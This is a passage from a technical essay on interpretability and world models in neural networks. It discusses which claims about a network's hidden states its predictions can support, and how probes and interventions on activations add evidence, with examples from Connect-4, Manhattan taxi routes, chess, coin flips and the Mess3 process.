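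For a transformer, the argument therefore shows only that the final activations at the latest token must differ whenever the next-token probabilities do. Li and colleagues suggest treating the activations of all the tokens at some middle layer as the transformer's internal state, since the rest of the computation depends on them. These activations may contain everything needed to work out a Connect-4 board without containing the board in any convenient form. The transformer could count the earlier moves again at every step, so its legal moves don't show that it keeps track of the position as the game goes on.

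### Claims that are true of every presentation

Behaviour can establish a claim about hidden structure if the claim is true of every presentation of the network's predictive law. Earlier sections provide several examples:

- Two histories give the same probabilities for all futures, or they don't.
- The Hankel matrix has rank r, so every hidden Markov model of the law needs at least r states.
- Reordering some document's tokens changes its probability, so no mixture of topics with independent tokens generates the law.
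- The past and future share a certain amount of information, so a recurrent memory must hold at least that much.

To test whether behaviour alone supports a claim, we can check whether the claim stays true when we replace the proposed structure with another that produces the same distribution over sequences. In the three-token example, "the next token is *a* with probability one half after *ab*" stays true when we replace the two topics with three, but "the network is undecided about the topic after *ab*" does not.

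### Lookup tables and equivalent programs

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued against inferring too much from behaviour by imagining a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. To reply, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way as the current one and copies the next line. Its replies are as sensible as those of the people who compiled the list, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own. The corresponding predictor is a table with one entry for each history. Such a table can have exactly the same law as a network, and then no test of outputs can distinguish the two.

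The psychologist John Anderson raised a related problem in 1978, during a debate over whether people think with picture-like images or sentence-like descriptions. Theories on both sides specify a representation and a process that uses it, and Anderson argued that a suitable change to the process can cancel out a change to the representation. He concluded that behavioural data could not settle the debate, although physiological data might.

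The rule for coin tosses from the last section provides a small example. After h heads and t tails, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). One program stores h and t and calculates this fraction. Another stores its latest prediction p and the number of tosses n. After each toss it replaces p with

p + (x − p)/(n + 3)

where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and then adds one to n. For heads, heads, tails, its predictions go from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5, just like those of the first program. Someone who looked for a stored count of heads would find one in the first program but not in the second. Changing the coordinates of a linear realization is an exchange of the same kind, since the new matrices compensate for the new vectors.

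### What limited memory rules out

Block's machine, a complete lookup table, is far too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a network with a trillion parameters has only 10¹² numbers to store what it has learned. If such a network predicts well on a wide range of prompts that were not in its training data, it must be using regularities that many prompts share, so we can reject a complete lookup table as an explanation.

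We can't infer from the size argument which regularities the network uses or how it uses them. A table for 20 coin tosses would need over a million entries, while each of the two programs above stores only two numbers. The argument therefore rules out the table but neither program. It also doesn't rule out a partial table combined with rules of thumb. Most of the 10⁹⁴ prompts are gibberish, and a network could memorize common phrases and approximate its predictions for the rest.

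A compact predictor can even score well without representing its subject at all. Vafa and colleagues consider a model of cumulative Connect-4 that ignores all previous moves and always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7. On a board with 1,000 rows, its predicted move is still legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

### Testing networks against known rules

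To design a better test, Vafa and colleagues use domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules. In each state, a token either is illegal or leads to one particular next state. They define a model as recovering the rules if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to exactly the continuations that the rules allow. A model that is right about the next token after every history meets this definition, but one that is right after nearly every history can be far from meeting it. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two states of the smallest such system differ in some legal continuation, but that continuation may be long, so a test of single tokens can miss the difference.

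Vafa and colleagues compare a model's behaviour after pairs of histories. In the compression test, both histories lead to the same state, and the score is the proportion of pairs for which the model allows the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the histories lead to different states, so some continuations are valid after one history but not the other. Recall is the proportion of these continuations that the model also allows after only that history. Precision is the proportion of the model's distinctions that are correct. Since networks give almost every token some probability, Vafa and colleagues count a token as allowed if its probability exceeds 0.01.

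Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes calculated with noisy distances, and on random walks.

| Training data | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
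|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origins and destinations. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it usually allowed different continuations after each. This inconsistency affected its routes when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its turns with random legal ones. With 1% replaced, the proportion of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The transformer trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced.

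Some of the low scores for distinction may come from the training data. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give no probability to a legal but wasteful turn, so it wouldn't recover every legal route. This doesn't explain the compression scores, since the best way to continue from an intersection to a given destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. It also doesn't apply to models trained on random walks, which include wasteful turns.

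Occasional random errors in following a correct map don't explain the random-walk transformer's behaviour. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes the transformer generated, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes, at the transformer's own error rate, and reconstructed a map from those. This second map was much closer to the real one.

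The pattern was similar in other domains. A network trained on synthetic Othello games did well on both tests, but one trained on championship games did poorly. GPT-4 correctly answered every fully specified logic puzzle about seating three people but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object that the 0.01 threshold is arbitrary. They instead call a network sound if its most probable move is legal after every legal history, and they search for counterexamples in chess. An adversary plays white and always moves legally. In the most effective attack, it chooses the move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

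The study trained 24 chess networks, using six datasets and four training methods. Networks trained on the larger datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on held-out games, but none of the 24 was sound. The attack forced an illegal move in 97% of attempts against the network trained on ten million random games with ordinary next-token training, and in about 39% of attempts against the network trained in the same way on 16 million human games. Even when white played the latter network's own preferred move, corrected if it was illegal, the network eventually made an illegal move as black in 29% of games.

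No number of legal moves can prove that a network is sound, though one illegal move proves that it isn't. Soundness would also be weak evidence of a world model, because a network that always passes is sound in any game where passing is always legal. A sound network may also leave out legal moves, and Balogh and Jelasity note that this is hard to avoid. They cite a 1967 result that no method can be guaranteed to learn exactly the right set of sequences from examples alone, even when a finite system of states generates them.

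### Testing for Bayesian inference about a coin

When a source's outputs are random, a test has to examine probabilities instead of legal moves. If a language model predicts coin flips by inferring a fixed bias, then after any history it must give heads the same probability on every future flip. This is the martingale property, which the last section used as a test. The earlier predictor, which gave heads a probability of 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after heads and 0.5 after tails, lacks this property. Before any flips, its probability of heads is 0.5 for the first flip but 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.55 for the second.

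In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models in this way. They showed each model 50 flips of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, then repeatedly had it generate 25 or 100 more. Under the hypothesis, the average generated flip should not drift as the sequence gets longer, and the relation between two generated flips should not depend on how far apart they are. Falck and colleagues compared the results with the range expected from an exact Bayesian predictor that starts with every bias equally likely.

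Over 25 flips, most of the models stayed within this range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, departures were more common. In another experiment, the models received 100 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and generated 50 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the expected range. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They concentrated on short sequences because long ones can make the test too strict. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the rule at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and 63% within 100.

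A failed test shows that the model doesn't treat the flips as independent given a fixed bias. The model could still be doing Bayesian inference about something else, since any predictor can be described as Bayesian if the hidden variable is the whole document. For example, a model trained on human text might reasonably allow for the possibility that a person invented the flips, and invented flips need not be exchangeable.

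Falck and colleagues also point out that generated sequences contain information that single forecasts lack. Before seeing any flips, a predictor that is certain the coin is fair and one that treats every bias as equally likely both give heads a probability of 1/2. After one head, the first still gives 1/2 but the second gives 2/3. A single forecast gives only the mean (the first moment) of a predictor's beliefs about the bias, while the probabilities of longer continuations give the higher moments. *BayesBench* (2026) tracks models' forecasts over 100 flips, but when it uses only forecasts of the next flip, it measures error only in the mean. Smaller models in that study often stayed too close to 1/2, while larger ones often became too confident.

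### What later tests found

Several later studies describe how, and how far, models depart from ideal Bayesian prediction. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes most of the errors to the models' priors about coins and reports that the models update on new flips roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The position paper *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) examined networks trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction. When these networks conditioned on their own outputs, their uncertainty shrank slightly over the first few steps and then levelled off. The initial shrinkage violates the martingale property.

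Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a similar pattern in ordinary question answering. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one output. The average probability of each option shifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given separately removed most of the shift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. For example, a sequence that starts with A or B at random and then alternates has stable averages, since each answer is A half the time, but every answer after the first is determined by the one before it.

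Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that shuffling a list of flips changes models' predictions, which would not happen under exact Bayesian inference about a fixed bias. They ask how much this reduces predictive accuracy. After 256 flips, log loss per flip was 0.020 bits higher for Qwen2.5-7B than for a Bayesian predictor, and 0.011 bits higher for Qwen2.5-14B. (Before scoring, they mixed each model's probabilities with 1% of a uniform distribution.) Order can still have a noticeable effect when the average excess is small. By a bound in the paper, an excess of 0.020 bits would allow predictions from two orderings of the same flips to differ typically by up to 17 percentage points.

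Agreement with a Bayesian predictor supports the Bayesian account only if rival accounts make different predictions. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the models with a rule that uses the observed frequency of each symbol as its probability. The models were closer to the Bayesian predictor, most clearly after short lists, where the frequency rule assigns unseen symbols zero probability. The comparison reveals little after long lists, because the two predictions are nearly the same. With 180 heads in 256 flips, the frequency rule gives heads a probability of 0.703, and the add-one rule from the last section gives 0.702.

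A close fit can also be due to features that several accounts share. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled how Llama-3.1-8B changes its answers when its prompt contains many examples of a particular persona. Their formula describes a growing belief in a latent concept, and its predictions for held-out conditions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities. But the formula lets evidence grow as an adjustable power of the number of examples, whereas for an exact Bayesian reasoner with independent examples, evidence would on average grow in proportion to their number. A rule that produced the same curve without any belief in a concept would fit equally well. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes a similar point about small transformers that closely match exact Bayesian predictions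 in controlled tasks. The match shows that a trained network can approximate such predictions, but not that training is Bayesian inference about the network's weights.

These tests can refute a structure more firmly than they can establish one. One clear failure rules out every model with that structure, but a pass leaves open any other structure that would also pass. The coin and Pólya's urn, for example, pass the same tests at every sequence length.

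### What an agent's choices reveal

More varied behaviour can identify more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) considers an agent that chooses actions to achieve a given goal. The paper shows how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices, assuming that the agent can see the full state of its environment and performs near-optimally on a large set of simple goals.

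An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose a button lights a lamp with probability 0.3. An agent whose only goal is to light the lamp presses the button, and would do the same if the probability were 0.1 or 0.9. Now let the agent choose one of two goals for the next 100 presses: the lamp lights at most k times, or it lights more than k times. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards. For any probability p, the choice changes at a value of k within 1 of 100p, so we can find p to within 0.01 without pressing the button.

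Real agents are not equally good at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore proposes sets of goals for which the best possible chance of success depends on a single transition. The goals for the button and lamp are one such set. An agent's skill at the goals in a set is evidence about its knowledge of that transition, but not about its knowledge of the rest of the environment.

This success doesn't solve the problem of hidden states. In a fully observed environment, the states are visible, so there is nothing to rename or mix, and only the probabilities are unknown. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the approach to partially observed environments. There, equivalent hidden-state models give the same probabilities to all observations under any course of action. If the goals concern only observations,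 any given strategy is equally likely to succeed under each model, so we can't tell from even a perfect agent's choices which model is right. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that its policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes the information needed to simulate the environment. An enormous table of goals and actions would encode it too, although it would not meet the definition of a world model that Li and colleagues propose.

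Watching an agent may reveal much less than choosing its goals. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study agents that plan with a learned world model, and ask whether a poor result is due to the planning or to the model. For example, an agent might always open door 1 when a better prize is behind another door. The error comes from the model if the prize is behind door 2, which the planner considers but the model undervalues, and from the planner if it is behind door 3, which the planner never considers. The agent's record is the same in both cases. Zhu and colleagues prove that such records, however long, can be compatible with any division of the error between planner and model, even when the planning method and the learned model are both known. In their construction, no method of inferring this division from the records can do better than guessing between the two extremes.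 An experimenter could obtain the missing information by trying the actions that the agent never tried.

### Limited numbers of prompts and inexact measurements

The theorems in earlier sections assume that we know a law exactly, but a researcher can test only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. If 10,000 prompts chosen at random produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.03% for prompts chosen in the same way. This bound doesn't apply to prompts chosen by an adversary. In the chess experiments, models with very high average accuracy still made illegal moves that a simple search could find.

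Measurement error also makes some conclusions easier to support than others. The source with symbols N, E, S and W has rank three if it repeats its last symbol with probability exactly 0.5, but rank four if the probability is 0.5001. Measurements accurate to 0.001 can show that the rank is at least three, because no law of rank two comes that close to the measured probabilities, but not that it is exactly three. More generally, inexact data can show that a simple structure is inadequate, but can't rule out a slightly more complicated one.

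Predictors with low average loss can also disagree widely after rare histories, as with the coin that occasionally switched. Suppose a history occurs before one token in a million. After it, one predictor gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. The second predictor's loss on that token is 6.6 bits higher, but this raises its average loss by less than 0.00001 bits per token.

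### Prompts that never occur in training

There is no correct probability to learn for prompts that the source never produces. Suppose that every training document is a string of at most 20 binary digits followed by an extra digit that indicates whether the number of 1s is odd or even. One network counts the 1s correctly at any length. Another counts them correctly in strings of up to 20 digits but outputs "even" for every longer string. Both predict the training source perfectly, so no amount of data from it favours one over the other.

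Balogh and Jelasity trained chess networks on games of at most 150 moves. Many of the networks became extremely unreliable once a game passed that length, especially those trained on large datasets to predict all the legal moves at once. The rules of chess don't change after 150 moves, so a network that had learned them in a general form would not have failed there.

They also tested whether the relatively good results for human games depended on familiar positions. The table shows how often the network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move after different openings. In the middle column, white played random legal moves, and in the last column white used the strongest attack.

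| Opening | Random play by white | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 11% | About 39% |
| 20 random legal moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random legal moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random legal moves | 50% | 86% |

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network seemed sound because it predicts moves that are good as well as legal, which keeps the game in positions similar to those it was trained on. A perfect predictor of games between strong human players need not distinguish illegal moves from terrible ones, since those players make neither.

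Such tests can still distinguish between hypotheses that fit a network's performance on training data equally well, as documents from new topics did in the experiments of Cagnetta and Christensen. But to call the network's answer to such a prompt right or wrong, we need a standard from outside the training data, such as the rules of chess or the streets of Manhattan. For most text, the standard would have to come from an assumption about how the source would have continued.

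## What probes and interventions inside the network add

Two networks with the same outputs can store different quantities in their activations. Probing those activations can therefore distinguish hypotheses that no prompt could. Interventions test whether the network relies on what a probe has found. However, some equivalences between hidden structures also hold inside the network, and probes can't distinguish those structures any better than prompts can.

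### Looking for belief states

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* began this line of work with experiments on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The researchers trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences. For every input sequence, they calculated the belief state of an ideal observer and recorded the network's final-layer activations, a list of 64 numbers. They then used linear regression to fit an affine map (a linear function plus a constant) from the activations to the beliefs. Each belief over the three states is a point in a triangle, and the Mess3 beliefs form a fractal, which the mapped activations closely reproduced.

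A regression with 64 inputs could fit a pattern by chance, so they ran several controls. A map fitted to 20% of the sequences had about the same error on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fitted map sent every sequence to the centre of the triangle. The error also fell gradually during training, along with the prediction loss. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* describes similar results from a method that doesn't use the beliefs. The method finds the directions in which the final activations vary most, and the activations form nearly the same fractal along those directions.

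For Mess3, much of this follows from accurate prediction. The probability of each token rises linearly with the belief in the corresponding state, so we can calculate the belief from the network's output. The final activations determine the output, so they must contain the belief too, whatever the network's mechanism. But accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that an affine map can extract the belief, because the network computes log-probabilities linearly from its final activations, while the belief is linear in the probabilities themselves.

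A second process, Random-Random-XOR, provides stronger evidence. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. An observer who joins partway through has to work out which bit of the block comes next. The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token and differ only in later predictions. Distances between belief states in the fitted representation matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match). Distances between next-token predictions matched the fitted distances with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore represented information beyond what is needed to predict the next token.

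A transformer's final activations at a token don't have to determine the probabilities of all continuations, because the transformer can go back to earlier tokens when it needs them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proves that they do if two conditions hold at every token. The activations must give the correct probabilities for the next token, and the activations and the next token together must determine the next final activations. We can then read off the next-token probabilities, choose a token, calculate the next activations and repeat to get the probability of any continuation. Ordinary training enforces only the first condition, so Teoh and colleagues add a training objective for the second.

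In the Random-Random-XOR network, an affine map could recover the beliefs from all the layers together but not from any single layer. The researchers note that the final layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token. They also cite a transformer, built by hand by Rick Goldstein, that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't imply a linear representation, and the experiments are evidence about the solutions that training finds.

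All these networks were tiny, and their sources had three to five hidden states. For natural language, a belief state would have more dimensions than the network's activations, so the network could at best store a compressed version. Researchers also couldn't calculate the correct beliefs to compare that version with.

### Other processes and architectures

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the experiments to two processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. The Bloch Walk has four tokens and a quantum model with a single qubit. The Moon process, from Fanizza and colleagues, has no finite quantum model either, only a linear realization of dimension three. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on these processes and on Mess3, then fitted affine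 maps from the activations of all layers to the predictive vectors of each process's smallest model.

The maps fitted well for trained networks and poorly for untrained ones. Riechers and colleagues also compared the angles between pairs of predictive vectors with the corresponding angles in the mapped activations. As a baseline, they repeated the comparison with a third-order Markov model of each process, which predicts from the last three tokens alone. The table gives the R² values for transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

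| Process | Smallest model | R² for smallest model | R² for third-order Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Three hidden states | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | One qubit | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Moon | Linear realization of dimension three | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.36 |

The comparison is fairly undemanding because the third-order model only approximates these processes and so isn't another presentation of the same predictive law. After the first three tokens, its state is the last three tokens, so its belief vectors for any two histories are either identical or at right angles. The low scores show that the networks don't keep a clean linear record of the last three tokens, but not whether the networks would fit one exact model better than another.

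The agreement in angles isn't separate evidence for the smallest model's coordinates either. The predictive law doesn't determine the angles between predictive vectors, since a change of coordinates alters them. The regression fits the activations to one choice of coordinates, so any close fit reproduces the angles in those coordinates.

### Exact rivals that fit equally well

The 0.7 binary chain shows what happens when the rival is exact. Suppose a network predicts the chain perfectly, and that an affine function of its activations gives q, the probability that the next symbol is 0. This is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after a 0 and 0.3 after a 1. The beliefs in three of the chain's two-state models are then affine functions of the activations too:

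| Model | Belief in A at the start, after a 0 and after a 1 | Belief in A as a function of q |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 | q |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.25q − 0.125 |
| a = 0.7, b = 0.3 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 2.5q − 0.75 |

A linear probe finds all three models equally well. If the network is slightly inaccurate, R² is still the same for each model, but the errors are 2.5 times as large for the last model as for the first, because its beliefs are 2.5 times as spread out. Someone who compared raw errors would wrongly conclude that the network represented the first model better than the others.

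Mess3 has exact rivals as well. If we replace each belief b in the usual model with

(b + 0.05) / 1.15

we get the beliefs of another three-state model with the same predictive law. After a single 0, the belief in state 0 is 0.850 in the usual model and 0.783 in the rival. The states themselves also differ. From state 0, the next token is 0 with probability 0.77 in the usual model and 0.84 in the rival. The rival's beliefs form the same fractal, slightly shrunk towards the centre of the triangle, and a probe that finds one set of beliefs finds the other.

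The predictive vectors of any two smallest linear realizations of the same process are linear functions of each other. Riechers and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry is unique only up to a linear transformation. Their experiments therefore support the claim that the networks linearly represent the predictive vector, but not that they represent beliefs about one set of hidden states rather than another.

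The same problem affects topics. We grouped the four coins with biases 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 into themes by either the direction or the strength of their bias. The belief in the heads-favouring theme is the sum of the beliefs in the 0.7 and 0.8 coins, and the belief in the strongly biased theme is the sum of the beliefs in the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. If a network linearly represents its beliefs about the coins, a linear probe can read out both themes, along with every other grouping. Successful topic probes, such as those in *Deep de Finetti*, therefore don't show how a network groups documents.

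### When a probe can tell structures apart

A probe can separate two structures if the beliefs in one contain information that prediction doesn't need. Having more states isn't enough. In Löhr's three-state model of the 0.7 chain, the belief in the always-0 state is 0.4 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, which is just q − 0.3.

A model of a fair coin can record whether the number of tails so far is odd or even. The record has no effect on the model's predictions, so no prompt can show whether a network keeps one. A probe could show this if it read the answer correctly for sequences that weren't used to fit it, and failed on an untrained network. We would then have learned something about the network, but the source could still be an ordinary coin. If the probe failed on the trained network too, we would learn less, because the network might store the answer in a form that the probe can't read.

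The last toss would be a poor target, because it is part of the input and a probe could probably read it even from an untrained network.

The two-topic and three-topic structures for three-token documents also differ in this way. After *aa*, *ab* and *bb*, the belief in the mostly-*a* topic is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an affine function of the next-token probabilities 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. In the three-topic structure, the belief in the even topic is 0.6, 1 and 0.6, which is not an affine function of those probabilities. If the network's activations after the three histories are equally spaced along a line, with *ab* in the middle, a linear probe can recover only the two-topic belief. If they form a triangle, it can recover both beliefs, but it could also recover any other three numbers we assigned to the histories. A convincing test therefore requires many more histories than the activation vector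 has dimensions, or new histories on which to check the probe.

### Activations in different coordinates

We can also change the coordinates of a network's activations without changing its predictions. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, gives the simplest version. Let z be the final activations and U the matrix that turns them into scores for the possible next tokens. For any invertible matrix G, replace them with

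z′ = Gz  and  U′ = UG⁻¹

Then U′z′ = UG⁻¹Gz = Uz, so every probability stays the same.

Suppose a network has two final neurons, z₁ and z₂, and its score for heads is 2z₁. If we replace z₁ with z₁ + z₂ and leave the second neuron alone, the same score equals twice the first neuron minus twice the second, so it now depends on both neurons. A linear probe can still recover the old z₁ by subtracting the second neuron from the first. The choice of coordinates therefore doesn't affect whether a linear probe can find a variable, but it does affect which neuron holds the variable and the distances between activations.

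Earlier layers allow less freedom because they apply nonlinear functions to individual neurons. Training may also favour some coordinates over others. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) use the term "privileged bases hypothesis" for the idea that individual neurons have a special role. They note that most of the evidence for it is indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with single neurons.

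Activations can also include components that have no effect on the next token. Hong considers a network whose state has one part that determines the next-token probabilities and a second part that doesn't affect them and changes by a random amount at each step. The network predicts tokens perfectly, so the second part can't be detected from its token loss. But if we forecast the network's own state several steps ahead without seeing the intermediate tokens, the expected squared error in the second part grows in proportion to the number of steps. This matters for systems that update their internal state repeatedly before producing a token.

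Some measurements of a network's internal workings follow approximately from its predictions. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) studied how strongly a model's output depends on each input token. They prove that if two sufficiently smooth models have similar next-token distributions, their outputs must respond similarly to small changes in the input. They also calculated how much attention each token in a document receives, averaged over all of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Across 67 models, each model's results had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others on the same document, compared with 0.02 for a different document. But individual heads generally have no counterpart in other models. Measuring how much a network relies on each token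 may therefore add little to what we know from its behaviour, but its predictions don't determine what a particular head does.

### How a network reaches its beliefs

Finding a belief in the last layer doesn't reveal how the network computed it. An ideal observer updates its belief one token at a time, starting each update from the previous belief. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* finds that one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 instead use attention to process all the earlier tokens in parallel. Each token pushes the representation towards the corner of the triangle for the hidden state associated with that token. The push is multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step back in the sequence, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other hidden states.

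With x = 0.15 and tokens that name the state correctly 60% of the time, the factor is 0.55. The table compares the exact belief in state 0 with the result of adding up these separate corrections:

| Tokens so far | Exact belief | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 00 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 000 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| 10 | 0.513 | 0.527 |

The sums overshoot because each token's contribution is calculated without accounting for what the other tokens already imply. Halfway through the network, after attention, the activations form a fractal close to the one these sums predict and visibly different from the fractal of exact beliefs. The rest of the layer then brings it close to the exact one. A network that updated its belief token by token could make the same predictions and have the same final activations, so this finding depends on examining the intermediate activations.

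### Changing a stored variable

A probe can find a variable that the rest of the network ignores. Li and colleagues note that this happens easily when there are many activations and the variable is simple, because some linear function of the activations is likely to match the variable by chance. The paper that reported beliefs in the Mess3 network says that it did not test whether the network uses them.

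One can test this by changing the variable and watching the output. Li and colleagues give an early example, a 2017 network that Radford and others trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The activation of a single neuron indicated whether a review was positive or negative. Holding this neuron at one while the network was writing made the text positive, and holding it at zero made the text negative.

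The best-known interventions involve Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer on lists of legal moves, without the rules or a view of the board. They fitted probes that predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. Suppose three squares in a row contain, in order, a disc of the player about to move, an opponent's disc and an empty space. The player may move to the empty square because this would trap the opponent's disc. If we change the stored colour of the middle disc, that move is no longer legal unless it traps a disc in another direction. A network that uses the stored board should stop predicting the move, while one that works from the move list alone should be unaffected.

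The researchers changed the activations until the probes' output matched a different board. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, even for positions that can't arise in a real game. This is good evidence that the network used the stored board. Li and colleagues add that later investigations found that the same network also relied on various brittle heuristics, so the board only partly explains its moves.

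Probes also separated two descriptions of the Othello board that imply the same behaviour. The first study needed nonlinear probes to read the colours of the discs accurately. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes worked well when trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so both predict the same legal moves. But the conversion isn't linear. If we write black as 1 and white as −1 for both the disc and the player about to move, the disc belongs to that player when the product of the two numbers is 1.

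When the conversion is affine, as in the 0.7 chain, interventions don't help distinguish the models. Changing the belief from 0.7 to 0.3 in the model with a = 1 and b = 0 requires the same change in activations as changing it from 1 to 0 in the model with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, so the network's output is the same.

Interventions, however, can produce activations that no text would produce. For example, we could change the activations until the probe gives q = 1. In the first model, this means that the next symbol is certain to be 0, but in the second it would be a belief of 1.75, which is not a probability. One network might respond by predicting 0 with certainty, while another might never go above 0.7. These networks would have the same predictive law, so the difference would be in their mechanisms. Li and colleagues recommend testing outside the normal range of activations for a related reason,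 to establish that a variable has a causal role.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Successful interventions are weaker evidence if we can choose the stored variables after the fact. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. They run the network on two inputs, copy a variable's value from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Since a variable may be spread over many neurons, they first apply an invertible map to the activations, change one part of the result, and then apply the inverse map.

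Sutter and colleagues prove that, if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, we can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. Roughly, different inputs must produce different activations, and the rest of the network must be able to produce every possible answer. The intuition is that a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself. It can identify the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variables for that input. After we change a variable, the inverse map only has to return activations from which the network produces the algorithm's new answer.

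They confirmed this on a task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They used nonlinear maps to match language models with random weights to an algorithm for the task, and predicted the effects of interventions with 100% accuracy. They also matched small trained models that can't do the task.

A smaller example uses the two programs for predicting coin tosses from the last section. The first program's counts of heads and tails, h and t, are related to the second program's latest prediction p and number of tosses n by

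h = p(n + 2) − 1  and  t = n − h

If we apply this conversion to the second program's memory, add one to h, and convert back, the program's later predictions are exactly those of the first program after the same change. Every intervention therefore confirms that the second program stores a count of heads if we allow this conversion, but we can't find the count if we allow only linear maps, because the formula multiplies p by n.

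One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. They agree that this avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle.

Another reply is to compare the network with an untrained one, using maps of the same complexity. Li and colleagues propose a control of this kind for probes. It would have exposed the most complicated maps in the sentence-completion task, since they worked perfectly on random networks. The linear probes for Mess3 pass this control.

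A third reply is that the complexity of the map might measure how directly a network implements an algorithm. This is based on an observation by Sutter and colleagues that as a language model trains, simpler maps are enough to match it to the algorithm. But they say there is no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth.

Even with the map restricted, the explanation may not be unique. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that many algorithms can match the same network. Several circuits, or parts of a network, may also explain its output equally well. Suppose a network calculates the same count in two places and averages the results. Either calculation alone reproduces the output, so a researcher who finds one may call it the explanation and never look for the other.

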